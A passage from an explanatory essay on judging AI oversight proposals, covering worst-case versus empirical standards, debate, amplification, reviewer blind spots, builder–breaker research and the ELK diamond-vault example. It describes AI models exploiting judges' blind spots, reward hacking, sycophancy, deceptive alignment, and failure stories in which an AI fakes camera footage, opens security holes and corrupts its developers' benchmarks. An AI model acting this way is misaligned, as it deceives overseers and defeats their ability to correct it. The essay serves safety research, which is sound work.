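# Worst-case guarantees and empirical adequacy as standards for AI oversight proposals

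## What is an oversight proposal, and what are the two standards for judging one?

An oversight proposal is a scheme for judging or training an AI system whose work people cannot fully check on their own. Most of these schemes use other AI systems to help people. The field that studies them is called scalable oversight because the oversight is meant to stay reliable as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces the term to Dario Amodei and colleagues, who in 2016 asked how to align a model in training with only limited human oversight. By 2022, Samuel Bowman and colleagues were using it to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires.

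Researchers disagree about when an oversight proposal is good enough. Some require it to work for any model that training might produce and against any strategy an adversary might use. Others accept a proposal if it performs well in tests on realistic tasks and its developers fix faults as they appear.

### Why human feedback stops being reliable

Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate or compare a model's answers, a separate reward model learns to predict these judgments, and training adjusts the original model so that its answers score higher. RLHF assumes that people rate good answers above bad ones, and *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that this assumption may fail once models surpass the people who supervise them.

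In his talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who has run experiments on debate with human judges, gives the example of a long report on public policy or scientific experimentation. A judge who does not understand the science can still tell whether the report reads well and sounds confident, so the judge's ratings reward those qualities. They reward correctness only to the extent that it correlates with good prose and confidence, and training can break that correlation.

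A little notation shows how. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) treats the case of an automatic verifier, but the algebra is the same for a person. Write R = 1 when the judge accepts an answer and c = 1 when the answer is correct, and suppose that the judge accepts every correct answer, so that the only mistakes are wrong answers accepted. Then

P(R = 1) = P(c = 1) + P(R = 1, c = 0).

Training raises the acceptance rate on the left. It can do this by making either correct answers or accepted errors more common, and the reward is the same either way. In an experiment in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a language model trained for long enough against an imperfect evaluator began to produce wrong solutions that the evaluator approved. Its accuracy collapsed while its reward kept rising. Mixing in prompts with known answers prevented the collapse, even when they made up only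 1 per cent of the total. This remedy requires known answers, which nobody has for the hardest tasks.

The evidence from human judges is weaker than its reputation suggests. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a 2025 conference paper, Wen and colleagues gave people three to ten minutes to check a model's answers, and reported that RLHF had made the model more convincing but no better at the tasks. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that, on the reading task, the training set-up had cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 per cent of the examples no longer contained the answer, and that the reward model was not given the story. When they fixed these faults and used a newer model, accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent during training. They reran only one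 setting and did not repeat the human study. They also accept that the incentive to mislead is real, but its strength in ordinary RLHF remains in doubt.

A clearer example is the update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released in April 2025. The updated model flattered users and endorsed their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), one likely contributor was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, which can favour agreeable answers. The company's offline tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. A few expert testers had said the behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway and began to withdraw it three days later. People could recognise this fault once they looked for it, but oversight proposals are for faults that people would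 not recognise even when looking for them.

### Four proposals

Amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling all use AI assistance to make the judge better.

Paul Christiano and colleagues proposed iterated amplification in 2018. A person splits a hard question into easier subquestions, gives them to copies of an AI model and combines the answers. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly, and the improved model helps the person answer harder questions in the next round.

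In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues introduced the same year, two AI systems take turns arguing for opposing answers before a weaker judge, who picks the winner. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the hope is that the judge can follow the dispute even without being able to solve the problem. Theorists have proved guarantees for idealised versions of debate.

Recursive reward modelling, proposed by Jan Leike and colleagues, also in 2018, trains AI systems to help people evaluate the work of other AI systems. With that help, people can rate work they could not rate alone, and their ratings train the system that helps with even harder tasks. There is early evidence for the basic step of AI-assisted evaluation. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment by Saunders and colleagues in which AI assistance helped human labellers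 find more flaws in text summaries.

In weak-to-strong training, a stronger model learns from a weaker model's labels, including the mistaken ones, in the hope that it will outperform the weaker model. The weaker model acts as the judge and does not improve. The method relies on the stronger model already knowing how to do the task, and on it learning what the labels were meant to convey instead of copying their errors.

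*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) says that such schemes are usually formalized using a function that encodes what people truly want and is hard for people to compute but easy for an AI. The same paper suggests that an AI's advantage may lie less in computation than in facts that it has learned and people have not. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found no documented case of a frontier laboratory using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

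### The two standards

Under the worst-case standard, a proposal passes only if no plausible model, input or opposing strategy makes it fail badly. "Worst case" can refer to any of the three, which causes some confusion. The best-known version of the standard is in Christiano's *My research methodology*. He looks for training methods that are competitive with ordinary ones and for which nobody can tell a plausible story that ends with an AI strategically deceiving its developers and resisting correction. One such story is enough to reject a method, even if nobody knows whether or when it would happen.

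One argument for the worst-case standard is that most techniques depend on what neural networks happen to learn and how they generalise, which may change as models grow. A scheme that works in the worst case does not depend on these facts, so it has a good chance of working on systems nobody has seen yet. Another argument is that the AI may work against its overseers. In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Buck Shlegeris imagines ten clever people searching an unaligned AI's proposed actions for hidden catches, and expects the AI to find something bad that all ten miss.

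Christiano expects at best convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a failure story, and he does not demand proof. He gave himself a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a scheme that survives such attempts, and named feasibility as one of his biggest concerns about the method.

Under the empirical-adequacy standard, a proposal passes if it performs well enough in tests that resemble its intended use. The case for this standard rests on a record of finding and fixing faults, which Jan Leike of Anthropic describes in *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026). In early 2025 he was growing nervous because models trained with heavy reinforcement learning were cheating on software tests and deceiving people in evaluations. Anthropic measured the problem with an auditing agent, an AI that tries to draw bad behaviour out of the model under test while another AI scores the result.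 Successive Claude models scored much better between May and November 2025. Some fairly simple additions to the training data reduced one class of misbehaviour, which the company calls agentic misalignment, to roughly zero.

According to Leike, people only need to build a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to carry the research further. A test therefore doesn't have to certify a superintelligence, only this model, whose work people could still read.

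Leike acknowledges that current methods depend on people understanding what models produce. Once people can no longer understand those outputs, he writes, improving a model would feel like climbing towards a high score on a test that nobody can inspect or fully trust. He calls this problem unsolved. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) similarly argues that more capable models measure as better aligned, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

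Most researchers mix the two standards. Christiano wants theory and applied work to run in parallel. He thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insight is coming, in which case only empirical work matters. The alignment team at UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, bases its case for debate on an argument about incentives in training and suggests adding tests of behaviour. Scott Garrabrant argues for mathematical care in *Optimization Amplifies*, but he calls certainty that an AI system will be safe an impossibly high standard.

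### A reviewer with ten blind spots

Suppose a reviewer approves or rejects an AI system's actions. The system has 10,000 possible actions. The reviewer judges 9,990 of them correctly and misjudges the other ten, which are harmful but look fine.

If all actions are equally likely, the error rate is 10/10,000, or 0.1 per cent, and a test on 1,000 random actions would find one mistake on average. But if the system can find the ten actions that the reviewer misjudges and prefers them, it will choose them nearly every time, and the error rate will approach 100 per cent.

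The reviewer has not changed. The error rate is a sum over actions, Σ p(a)·e(a), where e(a) depends on the reviewer and is 1 for the ten misjudged actions and 0 for the rest, and p(a) depends on the system and is the probability that it proposes action a. This reviewer is therefore right 99.9 per cent of the time on typical actions, yet a capable opponent can defeat the same reviewer almost every time. Researchers of both schools can agree on this description while disagreeing about which p to expect.

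Between these extremes, the system could draw n actions at random and pick one of the ten whenever one turns up. Its chance of finding one is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, which is about 1 per cent for 10 draws, 10 per cent for 100, 63 per cent for 1,000 and over 99 per cent for 5,000. *Optimization Amplifies* makes the same point with bell-curve numbers. The largest of a big enough batch of draws almost always lands more than four standard deviations above the mean, though a single draw almost never does. Garrabrant stresses that any optimisation has this effect, whether or not anything is working against the overseers. The search may be easier than random draws suggest, because human mistakes have a pattern. People lean on prior beliefs and biases, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) cautions that advanced systems may learn to exploit these.

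A search for approval need not end at one of the ten harmful actions, because the reviewer also approves good actions, and the harmful ones have no advantage unless they are easier to reach. An experiment with AI judges in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) fits this. The researchers planted loophole answers in a small model, then trained it against judges that scored 93 to 99 per cent on its ordinary answers. The model came to exploit its judge in 12 of 21 runs on hard problems, where correct answers were scarce, and in no run on easy ones.

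Shlegeris makes much the same distinction. If only a small fraction of possible actions are disastrous, that is very reassuring when the process choosing among them is indifferent to disaster, but not at all when an AI is selecting for it. He considers training itself indifferent, so if half of the models that training might find were aligned, the chance of getting an aligned one would be about half.

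### Training signal and deployment check

An oversight proposal may supply a training signal, a check at deployment, or both. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that much of the research is about training signals, but that the overseer at deployment is often a person deciding whether to accept a single model's answer. A reviewer can be adequate for one of these jobs but not the other.

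During training, the reviewer would wrongly approve about 1,000 of a million random actions. These approvals may do no damage at the time, since developers can run training in a sealed environment, but each makes the model slightly more likely to take actions that the reviewer misjudges. The error rate measured at the start may therefore not last. If the reviewer instead checks a finished model whose behaviour no longer changes, its approvals don't affect later actions, but every harmful action it approves takes effect. Over 100 random actions, there is a 10 per cent chance that it approves at least one. That risk may be tolerable for a system that drafts research notes, but not for one that could do irreversible harm with a single mistake.

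Formal guarantees are available for either use, and *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) offers one for a protocol that operates only at deployment. UK AISI's plan applies debate to both. The developers train a research assistant through debate and keep training it while it works, so that its error rate does not drift. They confine it to a low-stakes setting, where a few bad decisions can do only a little damage between rounds of retraining, and accept a small fraction of mistakes there. The rule is stricter for a finished research paper that leaves the sealed data centre. A checking model debates the paper n times, and the developers use it only if it passes every time. If each round let a bad paper through one time in ten, independently of the others, three rounds would let through one in a thousand. The extra rounds would not help against a fixed blind spot, like the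 reviewer's ten actions.

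## What can "worst case" refer to?

"Worst case" can refer to the opponent's choice of action, the model that training returns, or where the reviewer's mistakes fall, among other things. Researchers can consider the average or maximum harm over each of these. A reviewer with ten blind spots, for example, does well on average against random actions but fails against an opponent who can find the blind spots. Two people who both say "worst case" often have different maxima in mind.

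### Averages and maxima

Suppose a software company trains a model to write patches, which are small changes to a program. A reviewer approves or rejects each patch, and training makes the model more likely to write patches like the approved ones. The company then tests the finished model on ordinary jobs whose results it can check thoroughly. The model writes a harmful patch in one of every 200 jobs and the reviewer catches nine out of ten of these, so a harmful patch gets through in one of every 2,000 jobs. The company will use the model, with the same reviewer checking its work, if that rate is below one in 1,000.

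Let L = 1 when a harmful patch gets past the reviewer and L = 0 otherwise. L depends on the job x, the trained model m, the strategy s of any opponent and the pattern e of the reviewer's errors. The model depends on w, the facts about how neural networks learn. E denotes an average, and D is the distribution of ordinary jobs. Each row of the table sets one factor to its worst case and leaves the others as they are in the test.

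| What is at its worst | Quantity that must stay below 1 in 1,000 | Result for the patch-writing scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | E[L] over jobs x ∼ D | Passes, at 1 in 2,000 |
| The input | max over x of L | Fails, because the test itself included jobs with L = 1 |
| The trained model | max over m in M of E[L], where M is the set of models that fit the training data | Fails if M contains a model that writes a harmful patch in, say, one job in ten |
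| The opponent's strategy | max over s of E[L] | Fails, because an opponent who knows one blind spot can use it in every job |
| The judge's errors | max over e of E[L], among patterns with the same overall error rate | Fails if the errors can all fall on harmful patches |
| Facts about learning | max over w in W of E[L], where m ∼ Q(w), the distribution of models that training returns if w is true | Fails if, on some plausible account of learning, the model learns to please the reviewer |

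A maximum is never smaller than an average over the same range, so a scheme that passes with the maximum also passes with the average. A scheme that passes with the average can still fail with the maximum.

The maximum over inputs is so strict that a scheme fails if it allows one harmful patch on one strange job. It becomes useful when L counts a narrower kind of failure, such as a back door that the model inserts on purpose. A model might avoid that on every job, including jobs on which it makes ordinary mistakes. Christiano argues along these lines in the comments on *My research methodology*. He says that few failures are so clearly different from what people want that they can hope to avoid them even in the worst case. He thinks an AI deliberately deceiving its developers is one of them, though he adds that this does not make it easy to avoid. He has no such hope of building a bridge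 that never falls down, since a heavy enough load will always break it.

The set of models M that the maximum ranges over also needs a limit. For any job outside the training data, some function fits the training data as well as the trained model does but produces a harmful patch. If M includes every such function, every training method fails, which is roughly what the no-free-lunch theorems in learning theory show. Researchers therefore have to restrict M to models that training might plausibly return, and much of the argument is about what counts as plausible. They can also settle for a weaker guarantee. No method predicts well on every possible sequence of data, but some methods have a total error on any sequence that is not much greater than that of the best model in a fixed set. This guarantee limits how many mistakes a system makes, but not how bad any one of them is.

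When there is an opponent, it also matters who moves first. Suppose there are two kinds of attack and the reviewer has time to check for only one. No attack succeeds if the reviewer sees which kind is coming, but every attack succeeds if the reviewer has to commit first and the opponent finds out. In symbols, with d for the defence, the first case is max over s of min over d, and the second is min over d of max over s. The second value is always at least as large as the first. A reviewer who secretly tosses a coin for each patch to decide which kind to check for would catch half the attacks.

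The judge's errors can do damage even without an opponent. Suppose the company's reviewer misjudges one patch in 100, mostly by rejecting good ones. If the same number of errors fell where they did the most harm, the reviewer would miss every harmful patch, and harmful patches would get through in one job in 200, ten times as often as in the test. A company that knew only the overall error rate could not rule this out. A common human weakness, such as a tendency to trust tidy code, could produce this pattern.

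Christiano's own worst case is the last row of the table. A network that is rewarded for approved patches might learn to write good code or to write code that the reviewer will like, and the two look the same wherever the reviewer judges correctly. He wants a training method that works no matter which of the two networks tend to learn. He acknowledges that theoretical computer scientists usually mean something else by "worst case". Theirs might be a particular graph, a set of points joined by links, on which an algorithm runs slowly. They can specify the whole graph, but a story about the world has too many details for anyone to specify them all. Christiano concedes that the theorists' sense of what counts as a hard case is better grounded than his, though he thinks the difference in practice is usually one of degree.

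### Rare bad actions and rare bad models

In *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, Shlegeris separates several reasons for assuming that things will go badly, because he thinks researchers often conflate them. He had made this mistake himself by treating a model's training process as if it were an opponent, like the model itself.

A misaligned model may well be an opponent, searching for whatever its overseers will miss. Shlegeris agrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long urged alignment researchers to think like computer security experts, that people facing such a model need systems they can strongly argue are infallible. Developers gain little by blocking some of the ways a misaligned model could get through training if it can use the others. Shlegeris differs from Yudkowsky mainly about when a model would act against its developers. He puts less weight on a model breaking out during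 training and more on one waiting until its developers connect it to the internet.

Developers usually train networks by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly makes small adjustments to the network's internal numbers to reduce its error on the training examples. SGD may return a model that would harm people, but unlike an opponent, it doesn't select models for the harm they would do. The question about training is therefore how common such models are among those that SGD might return. Showing that one could exist isn't enough, because a model that nobody ever trains can't do anything.

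The risk is therefore an average over models and a maximum over strategies:

risk = E over m ∼ Q of [max over s of L(m, s)],

where Q is the distribution of models that training returns.

For example, suppose one trained model in five is misaligned, and the developers train a new model whenever they catch a misaligned one. There are ten tricks for getting past their checks, and they block nine. If each misaligned model can use only one trick, and all ten tricks are equally common, the chance of ending up with a misaligned model falls from 20 per cent to 0.02/(0.80 + 0.02), or 2.4 per cent. But if every misaligned model can use all ten tricks and uses the one that still works, the chance stays at 20 per cent.

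A researcher who takes the maximum in both places will reject any training method that could conceivably return a bad model, while one who takes the average in both will underestimate a hostile model.

Bad models could still be common. Shlegeris mentions an argument by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that there are more paths to deceptive alignment than to robust alignment. A deceptively aligned model behaves well during training for the sake of some other goal. The argument requires only that most of the models SGD can find are bad, not that SGD selects for deceptive ones. However, having more paths doesn't necessarily make deceptive alignment more likely, since SGD reaches some models far more easily than others. SGD also favours models that score well, so a faulty judge can make bad models common even if nothing in the training process is meant to produce them, as in Lyu and colleagues' experiment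 with planted loopholes.

A probability of one half can mean two things here. If each training run independently had an even chance of producing an aligned model, developers could train ten models and would almost certainly get at least one that was aligned, though they would still have to work out which. But the probability may instead reflect ignorance about w, the facts about learning. In that case, all ten runs may have the same outcome, and repeating them adds little safety.

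The trainer and the model are also not fully separate. If the model becomes misaligned halfway through training, it may behave in ways that influence the rest of the process, and the distribution Q would then partly reflect an opponent's choices. Shlegeris's correction applies most clearly to bad models that never arise.

### The comparison with cryptography

People can also assume the worst without thinking it likely. The cryptographers who invented public-key cryptography asked whether two people could communicate privately even if an eavesdropper read every message between them. Shlegeris imagines someone calling this unrealistically pessimistic because most messages have no eavesdropper. A cryptographer can agree and still keep the assumption, because it is simple to work with and a method that is secure against constant spying is also secure against occasional spying. If no such method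 exists, people learn that they need another way to keep their messages from being read.

Alignment researchers make similar assumptions. They look for safety methods that cost little more than ordinary training, so that a careful developer would not fall behind a careless one. Such methods would matter most if companies and governments failed to coordinate at all, but researchers can pursue them without expecting such a failure. Shlegeris's other example is relaxed adversarial training, which looks for descriptions of situations in which a model would behave badly, without having to construct the situations in full. Researchers working on it assume that they have no tools for reading a network's internals. They expect to have some, but want a method that works without them.

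The patch-writing company could likewise design its review as if the model were trying to plant back doors. This would take some effort, but it could be worthwhile even if the model turned out to be harmless. As Shlegeris accepts, the assumption would stop being useful if it made the problem impossible to solve.

A cryptographic proof covers only the attacks that its assumptions allow. For example, a proof that nobody can read a message in transit does not cover someone breaking into the recipient's computer. In the comments on *My research methodology*, the cryptographer Wei Dai asked Christiano why the comparison with cryptography had not made him much more pessimistic about alignment, as it had Dai. Christiano replied that theorists can usually describe attacks on real systems in advance, and that the systems stay vulnerable mostly because people give security a low priority. He guessed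 that someone with his theoretical background could take almost any system with a supposed security proof and quickly describe attacks that the proof does not rule out.

As a test he proposed SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers. After skimming a paper that models its security, he expected that people already knew of important weaknesses in the model. This was a guess, and he said he might become more pessimistic if he worked through cases where expert analyses had failed subtly. If he is right, the failures of "provably secure" systems are evidence more of narrow assumptions and careless use than of the difficulty of reasoning about worst cases.

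Christiano also doubted how far the comparison holds, because alignment seems to him to be more about not creating an adversary. AI developers have a large influence on what their model becomes, whereas cryptographers have no say in who the eavesdropper is.

### From naive alignment to security mindset

A commenter on *My research methodology* asked Christiano whether a scale of five grades captured how his approach differs from others. The grades describe when researchers are satisfied with a scheme:

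1. **Naive alignment:** they can tell a story about how the scheme works.
2. **Typical-case alignment:** they have tried hard to think of ways it could fail, and failure still does not seem the most likely outcome.
3. **Worst-case alignment:** they have tried hard and can't think of any plausible way it could fail.
4. **Ordinary paranoia:** they can't think of any way it could fail that is logically and physically possible.
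5. **Security mindset:** they can also write out an argument that it won't fail, using concrete premises that are each very likely to be true and contain no value-laden concepts.

The commenter expected many AI companies to stop at the first grade and the better ones, with large and respected safety teams, at the second. Christiano's method was the third. The commenter associated the fifth with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. The names of the top two grades resemble a distinction Yudkowsky makes. According to a summary of Quintin Pope's *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky holds that keeping a system secure takes deeper skills than ordinary paranoia.

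The patch-writing scheme easily reaches the first grade, since the reviewer rewards good patches. It may reach the second, because the test went well and the company may judge serious trouble unlikely. It fails the third once someone points out that the model could be learning what the reviewer likes. The step from the second grade to the third is the largest on the scale, because a failure with a 10 per cent chance may be acceptable at the second but is enough to reject the scheme at the third.

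Christiano replied that he doesn't see the third and fourth grades as very different. He said that plausibility is a spectrum, that nobody has to draw a firm line on it, and that researchers can keep going until even the most plausible remaining failure is obviously absurd. In the notation of the table, both grades take a maximum over w, but the set W is larger for the fourth. Christiano's W is already large, because he treats a failure story as plausible until someone shows that it is not, as he told Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher.

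He called the fifth grade a further step in the same method. After searching for failure stories for a while, researchers can ask why none seems possible and try to turn the answer into an argument. The further they take this, the more he expects experiments to replace this kind of theory.

But the fifth grade changes the kind of evidence. At the third and fourth grades, a scheme passes because people searched for failures and found none, so the result depends on how inventive they were. At the fifth, a written argument gives outsiders premises to check, even if they could never have come up with a failure story themselves.

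### Forecasts and design assumptions

Suppose the company considers two accounts of how networks learn. If the first is right, which it thinks 95 per cent likely, the scheme has a 1 per cent chance of ending in disaster. If the second is right, which it thinks 5 per cent likely, the chance is 60 per cent. The overall forecast is 0.95 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 4 per cent. Someone designing for the worst case works with the 60 per cent. The two figures don't conflict, because the 60 per cent assumes that the second account is right. But a critic who takes it for the overall forecast will think the designer far too pessimistic, and a designer who forgets the assumption may start to make the same mistake.

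Mary Phuong suggested to Shlegeris that his reasons address two separate questions: when people should believe that things will go badly, and when they should concentrate their efforts on the cases in which things do. An opponent, or a pool of mostly bad models, is a reason to believe that things will go badly. The cryptographer's wish for a general solution is a reason to concentrate on the bad cases, as is the wish to work where an extra researcher makes the most difference.

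How to answer the objection that a worst-case assumption is far-fetched depends on what "worst case" means. If it means that an opponent is choosing the action, Shlegeris would grant that the harmful action is strange but still expect it, because something is selecting for such actions. The critic would then have to show that there is no such selection, or that harmful actions don't exist or are too hard to find. If it means that most available models are bad, the two sides disagree about the distribution of models and should argue about that. If the assumption is only part of a design, Shlegeris would concede that the situation is unlikely and keep using the assumption.

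Two more of his reasons fit less neatly. One is that many things could go wrong, each of them unlikely, and the designer has to prevent them all. His example is a terrorist who joins the people labelling an AI's training data and poisons it. He doesn't think this likely, but he suspects there are about a hundred equally plausible scenarios. He gives no probabilities, but if each scenario independently had a 1 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 63 per cent. It would then make sense for a designer to guard against each scenario and for a forecaster to worry about the total. The other reason, which Ryan Greenblatt suggested, is that people's plans generally turn out to be too optimistic.

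One reviewer called the post banal, a list with nothing connecting its items, and complained that the remark about over-optimistic plans looked like an afterthought. The reviewer also objected that the post lists replies to a sceptic without explaining any deep difference between the reasons. That is a fair criticism of the replies, and Phuong's two questions, which come only at the end, explain the difference better. But the point about SGD does more than answer a sceptic, because it changes which quantity a researcher has to estimate. Another reviewer wrote that the post had exposed a confusion they hadn't known they had and given them a good framework for thinking about it.

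Christiano's post set off a dispute of this kind. He had first described an AI that deceives its developers and resists correction as an extreme and somewhat strange failure, which people should be able to avoid whatever the facts about learning turned out to be. A commenter objected that such behaviour is the default result of optimising for almost anything, and that nobody could yet sketch a program that avoids it. Another commenter replied that most possible bridge designs would collapse at once, yet newly finished bridges nearly always stay up because engineers don't choose designs at random. Someone answered that the comparison holds only if somebody knows how to design a bridge that stands, and nobody can do the equivalent for AI.

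The bridge argument was about a forecast, but Christiano had been making a claim about what good design can achieve. He compared the failure to a malicious file that starts recording a user's keystrokes when the user unzips it. He agreed that this might happen by default without countermeasures, but said that properly written software should prevent it, whatever turns out to be true about compression. He reworded the sentence in his post. His forecast was milder than his critic's, but mostly for other reasons. He thought his greater hope for new alignment techniques might lower his estimate of the total risk by 25 to 50 per cent, but more of the disagreement came from his belief that improvised methods could work until early AI systems had changed the situation completely.

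## How does builder–breaker research work?

Christiano looks for a training method that works even in the worst case. He alternates between proposing a method, as the builder, and trying to tell a plausible story about how it fails, as the breaker.

### The procedure

In *My research methodology*, Christiano starts from an "unaligned benchmark", an ordinary way to train a capable AI without special safety measures. A story defeats a proposal if it ends with the AI turning on its developers, or if it shows that the method would cost far more than the benchmark or produce a much weaker system.

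If he can't think of a failure story, he makes the proposal more precise so that it is easier to attack. If it becomes a complete algorithm and he still has no failure story, it is time to implement it. If he does have a failure story, he makes it more precise to see whether it contradicts itself or something he knows about the world. If it does, it no longer counts against the proposal. Otherwise, he repairs or replaces the proposal.

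When every proposal has failed and he has no new ideas, he searches the old stories for contradictions, and may add an assumption about the world that rules some of them out. His example is the strategy-stealing assumption, roughly that people with aligned AI can gain influence as effectively as an unaligned AI could. He may also try to merge the stories into a general account of why alignment is impossible. He also counts that as a success, since it could show what further assumptions any solution would need.

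A commenter on the post pointed out that computer scientists use a similar loop to write programs automatically. They want an x that works for every y:

∃x ∀y P(x, y).

Here x is a training method, y is a plausible way the world could be, and P(x, y) means that x is safe in y. Finding an x that is safe in every y is hard, so the searcher keeps a list of worlds in which earlier methods failed. The searcher finds an x that is safe in every world on the list, looks for a new y in which that x fails, adds that y to the list and starts again. A computer running this loop can sometimes establish that there is no y in which the current x fails, but builder–breaker researchers can only report that they haven't thought of one.

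The loop is attractive mainly because it is fast. Thinking of one way an algorithm could fail is often easier than finding out how it behaves in practice. Researchers can also use very simple imagined cases, because a worst-case method has to work in those too.

### From human feedback to imitative generalization

Christiano's first example is training on human feedback. An AI sees the world through cameras and acts on it through motors. Its developers train a model to predict what the cameras will show after any series of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the plan whose video would get the best rating.

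In the failure story, the predictive model predicts the world better than people can, including how some plans would gain influence in ways people wouldn't notice. The AI could use that influence to tamper with the cameras and show fake footage, which can look better than any future it could really bring about. The search for a highly rated plan therefore leads to one that quietly gathers resources and fakes the footage.

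Christiano then adds detail to the story. An AI designing a computing cluster might change some configuration files in a way that opens a security hole, and send a harmless-looking email that enlists an outside attacker. It could then corrupt the benchmarks its developers use to measure the cluster's performance. Christiano thinks something like this is pretty likely eventually, though far from certain, and that it might take a long time. He rejects the method because he finds no contradiction in the story.

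The natural fix is to give the people AI assistants that point out consequences they have missed. Iterated amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling are all versions of this idea, and Christiano gives one failure story for all three. In it, the AI learns its model of the world by gradient descent, which tries a great many possible models of physics on a great many videos. The resulting model predicts what the cameras will show and also things they can't see, such as what code a computer is running. Finding this model took far more work than the AI can do while answering a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous to store in its weights. As a result, nobody can break the work into pieces for an assistant to explain or for debaters to dispute.

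If the developers refuse to use the model because they can't check it, they fall behind competitors who do. But if they use it, the AI may find a plan in which computers out of view take over the cameras, and the assistants have no way to tell the developers.

Imitative generalization is meant to solve this. Developers search, perhaps with help from AI assistants, among models that people can understand, instead of letting gradient descent find one that they can't. They look for a model that seems plausible to people and lets them predict the videos. People could then use the same model to work out whether someone had tampered with the camera.

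This time the story is about atoms. Suppose the best model describes the world at a very low level, and there is an easy way to read the video data straight out of the simulation. The search prefers models with a high value of

log P(model) + log P(data | model),

where the first term rewards simplicity and the second rewards good predictions. Facts that connect atoms to people and cameras would make the model longer, which lowers the first term. They wouldn't raise the second, because the model already predicts every pixel. The search therefore leaves them out, and people end up with a model that predicts the video perfectly but can't tell them who is in the room.

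When Christiano looked more closely, he found that this story didn't work, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world it is simulating, and no computer can run a detailed physical simulation that includes itself. But he concluded that a milder version could probably happen, in which the AI uses rough shortcuts for some parts of the world and still thinks at a lower level than people do, or just in a simple but alien way. He then went back to improving or replacing the method.

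One commenter asked why people wouldn't notice that they could learn nothing they cared about from the model, and have the AI look for a different one. They could, but they would be giving up the best predictor, and under Christiano's rules a method also fails if it can't compete.

His estimate of a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a scheme with no known failure story comes from what he calls "a soup of optimistic intuitions". The problem had looked much harder to him ten years earlier. He also finds that theoretical problems surprisingly often end in either a solution or a clear picture of why there isn't one, and he hopes worst-case alignment will too. If he fails, he expects to have some simple hard cases in which misalignment seems inevitable.

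Success would not prove that the method is safe, and he doesn't expect to have such a proof. Experiments could still reveal failures that nobody had imagined. They would also have to measure how many more resources the safe method needs than the ordinary one. A theoretical argument might establish that the increase is bounded, but it matters a great deal whether the safe method needs 1.01 times the resources or 101 times.

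### The guarded vault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, often called the ELK report, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) applied the method to a single problem: how to get a model to report what it knows. They wrote it at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that Christiano founded.

In their example, an AI runs a vault that guards a diamond. The vault has too many sensors and moving parts for its owners to operate it themselves. A predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI carries out the series of actions that looks best. But some series are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

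To predict the video correctly, the predictor must account for the fake or the tampering, so its internal calculations contain information about what happened. The builder therefore adds a reporter, an extra part of the network that reads those calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?"

**Easy questions.** The builder first suggests training the reporter on cases so simple that people are sure of the answers, hoping it will also answer hard questions honestly. The breaker imagines that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, diagrams whose arrows show which variables depend on which. Two reporters would then do equally well in training. A *direct translator* finds the predictor's variables for the diamond's location and translates them into human terms. A *human simulator* works out what a person watching the video would believe and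 reports that.

Since people are right about all the training cases, the two reporters give the same answers and have the same training error. If people did make a mistake, the human simulator would score better, because it would copy the mistake. But when a thief hides the theft well enough to fool people, the direct translator answers that the diamond is gone and the human simulator answers that it is safe.

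The builder now has a person operate the vault, try to fool the people watching, and label the footage. Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could discover. The operator thinks of weaknesses 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90, finds nothing wrong and concludes that there was no tampering. A reporter that imitates the observer gets this case wrong, so training should favour the direct translator.

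The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. This reporter catches everything the operator catches, except perhaps in cases that also fool the predictor and the direct translator. It still fails if the AI exploits a fact about transistors that no person knows.

**Automated science.** The builder then uses AI assistants to teach people about transistors and everything else the predictor has learned. Christiano and colleagues suppose, for the sake of argument, that debate or amplification can produce honest assistants. The breaker answers that gradient descent may discover things with much less computation than science needs. They compare this to AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. A system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does might need far more computation to train. If the developers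 can't use much more computation than the benchmark does, people won't learn everything the predictor has learned. A reporter can then simulate the best-informed people possible within that limit, match every label and still miss some thefts.

**A penalty for complexity.** Better labels have not separated the two reporters, so the builder adds a penalty and trains the reporter to minimise

training error + λ × complexity,

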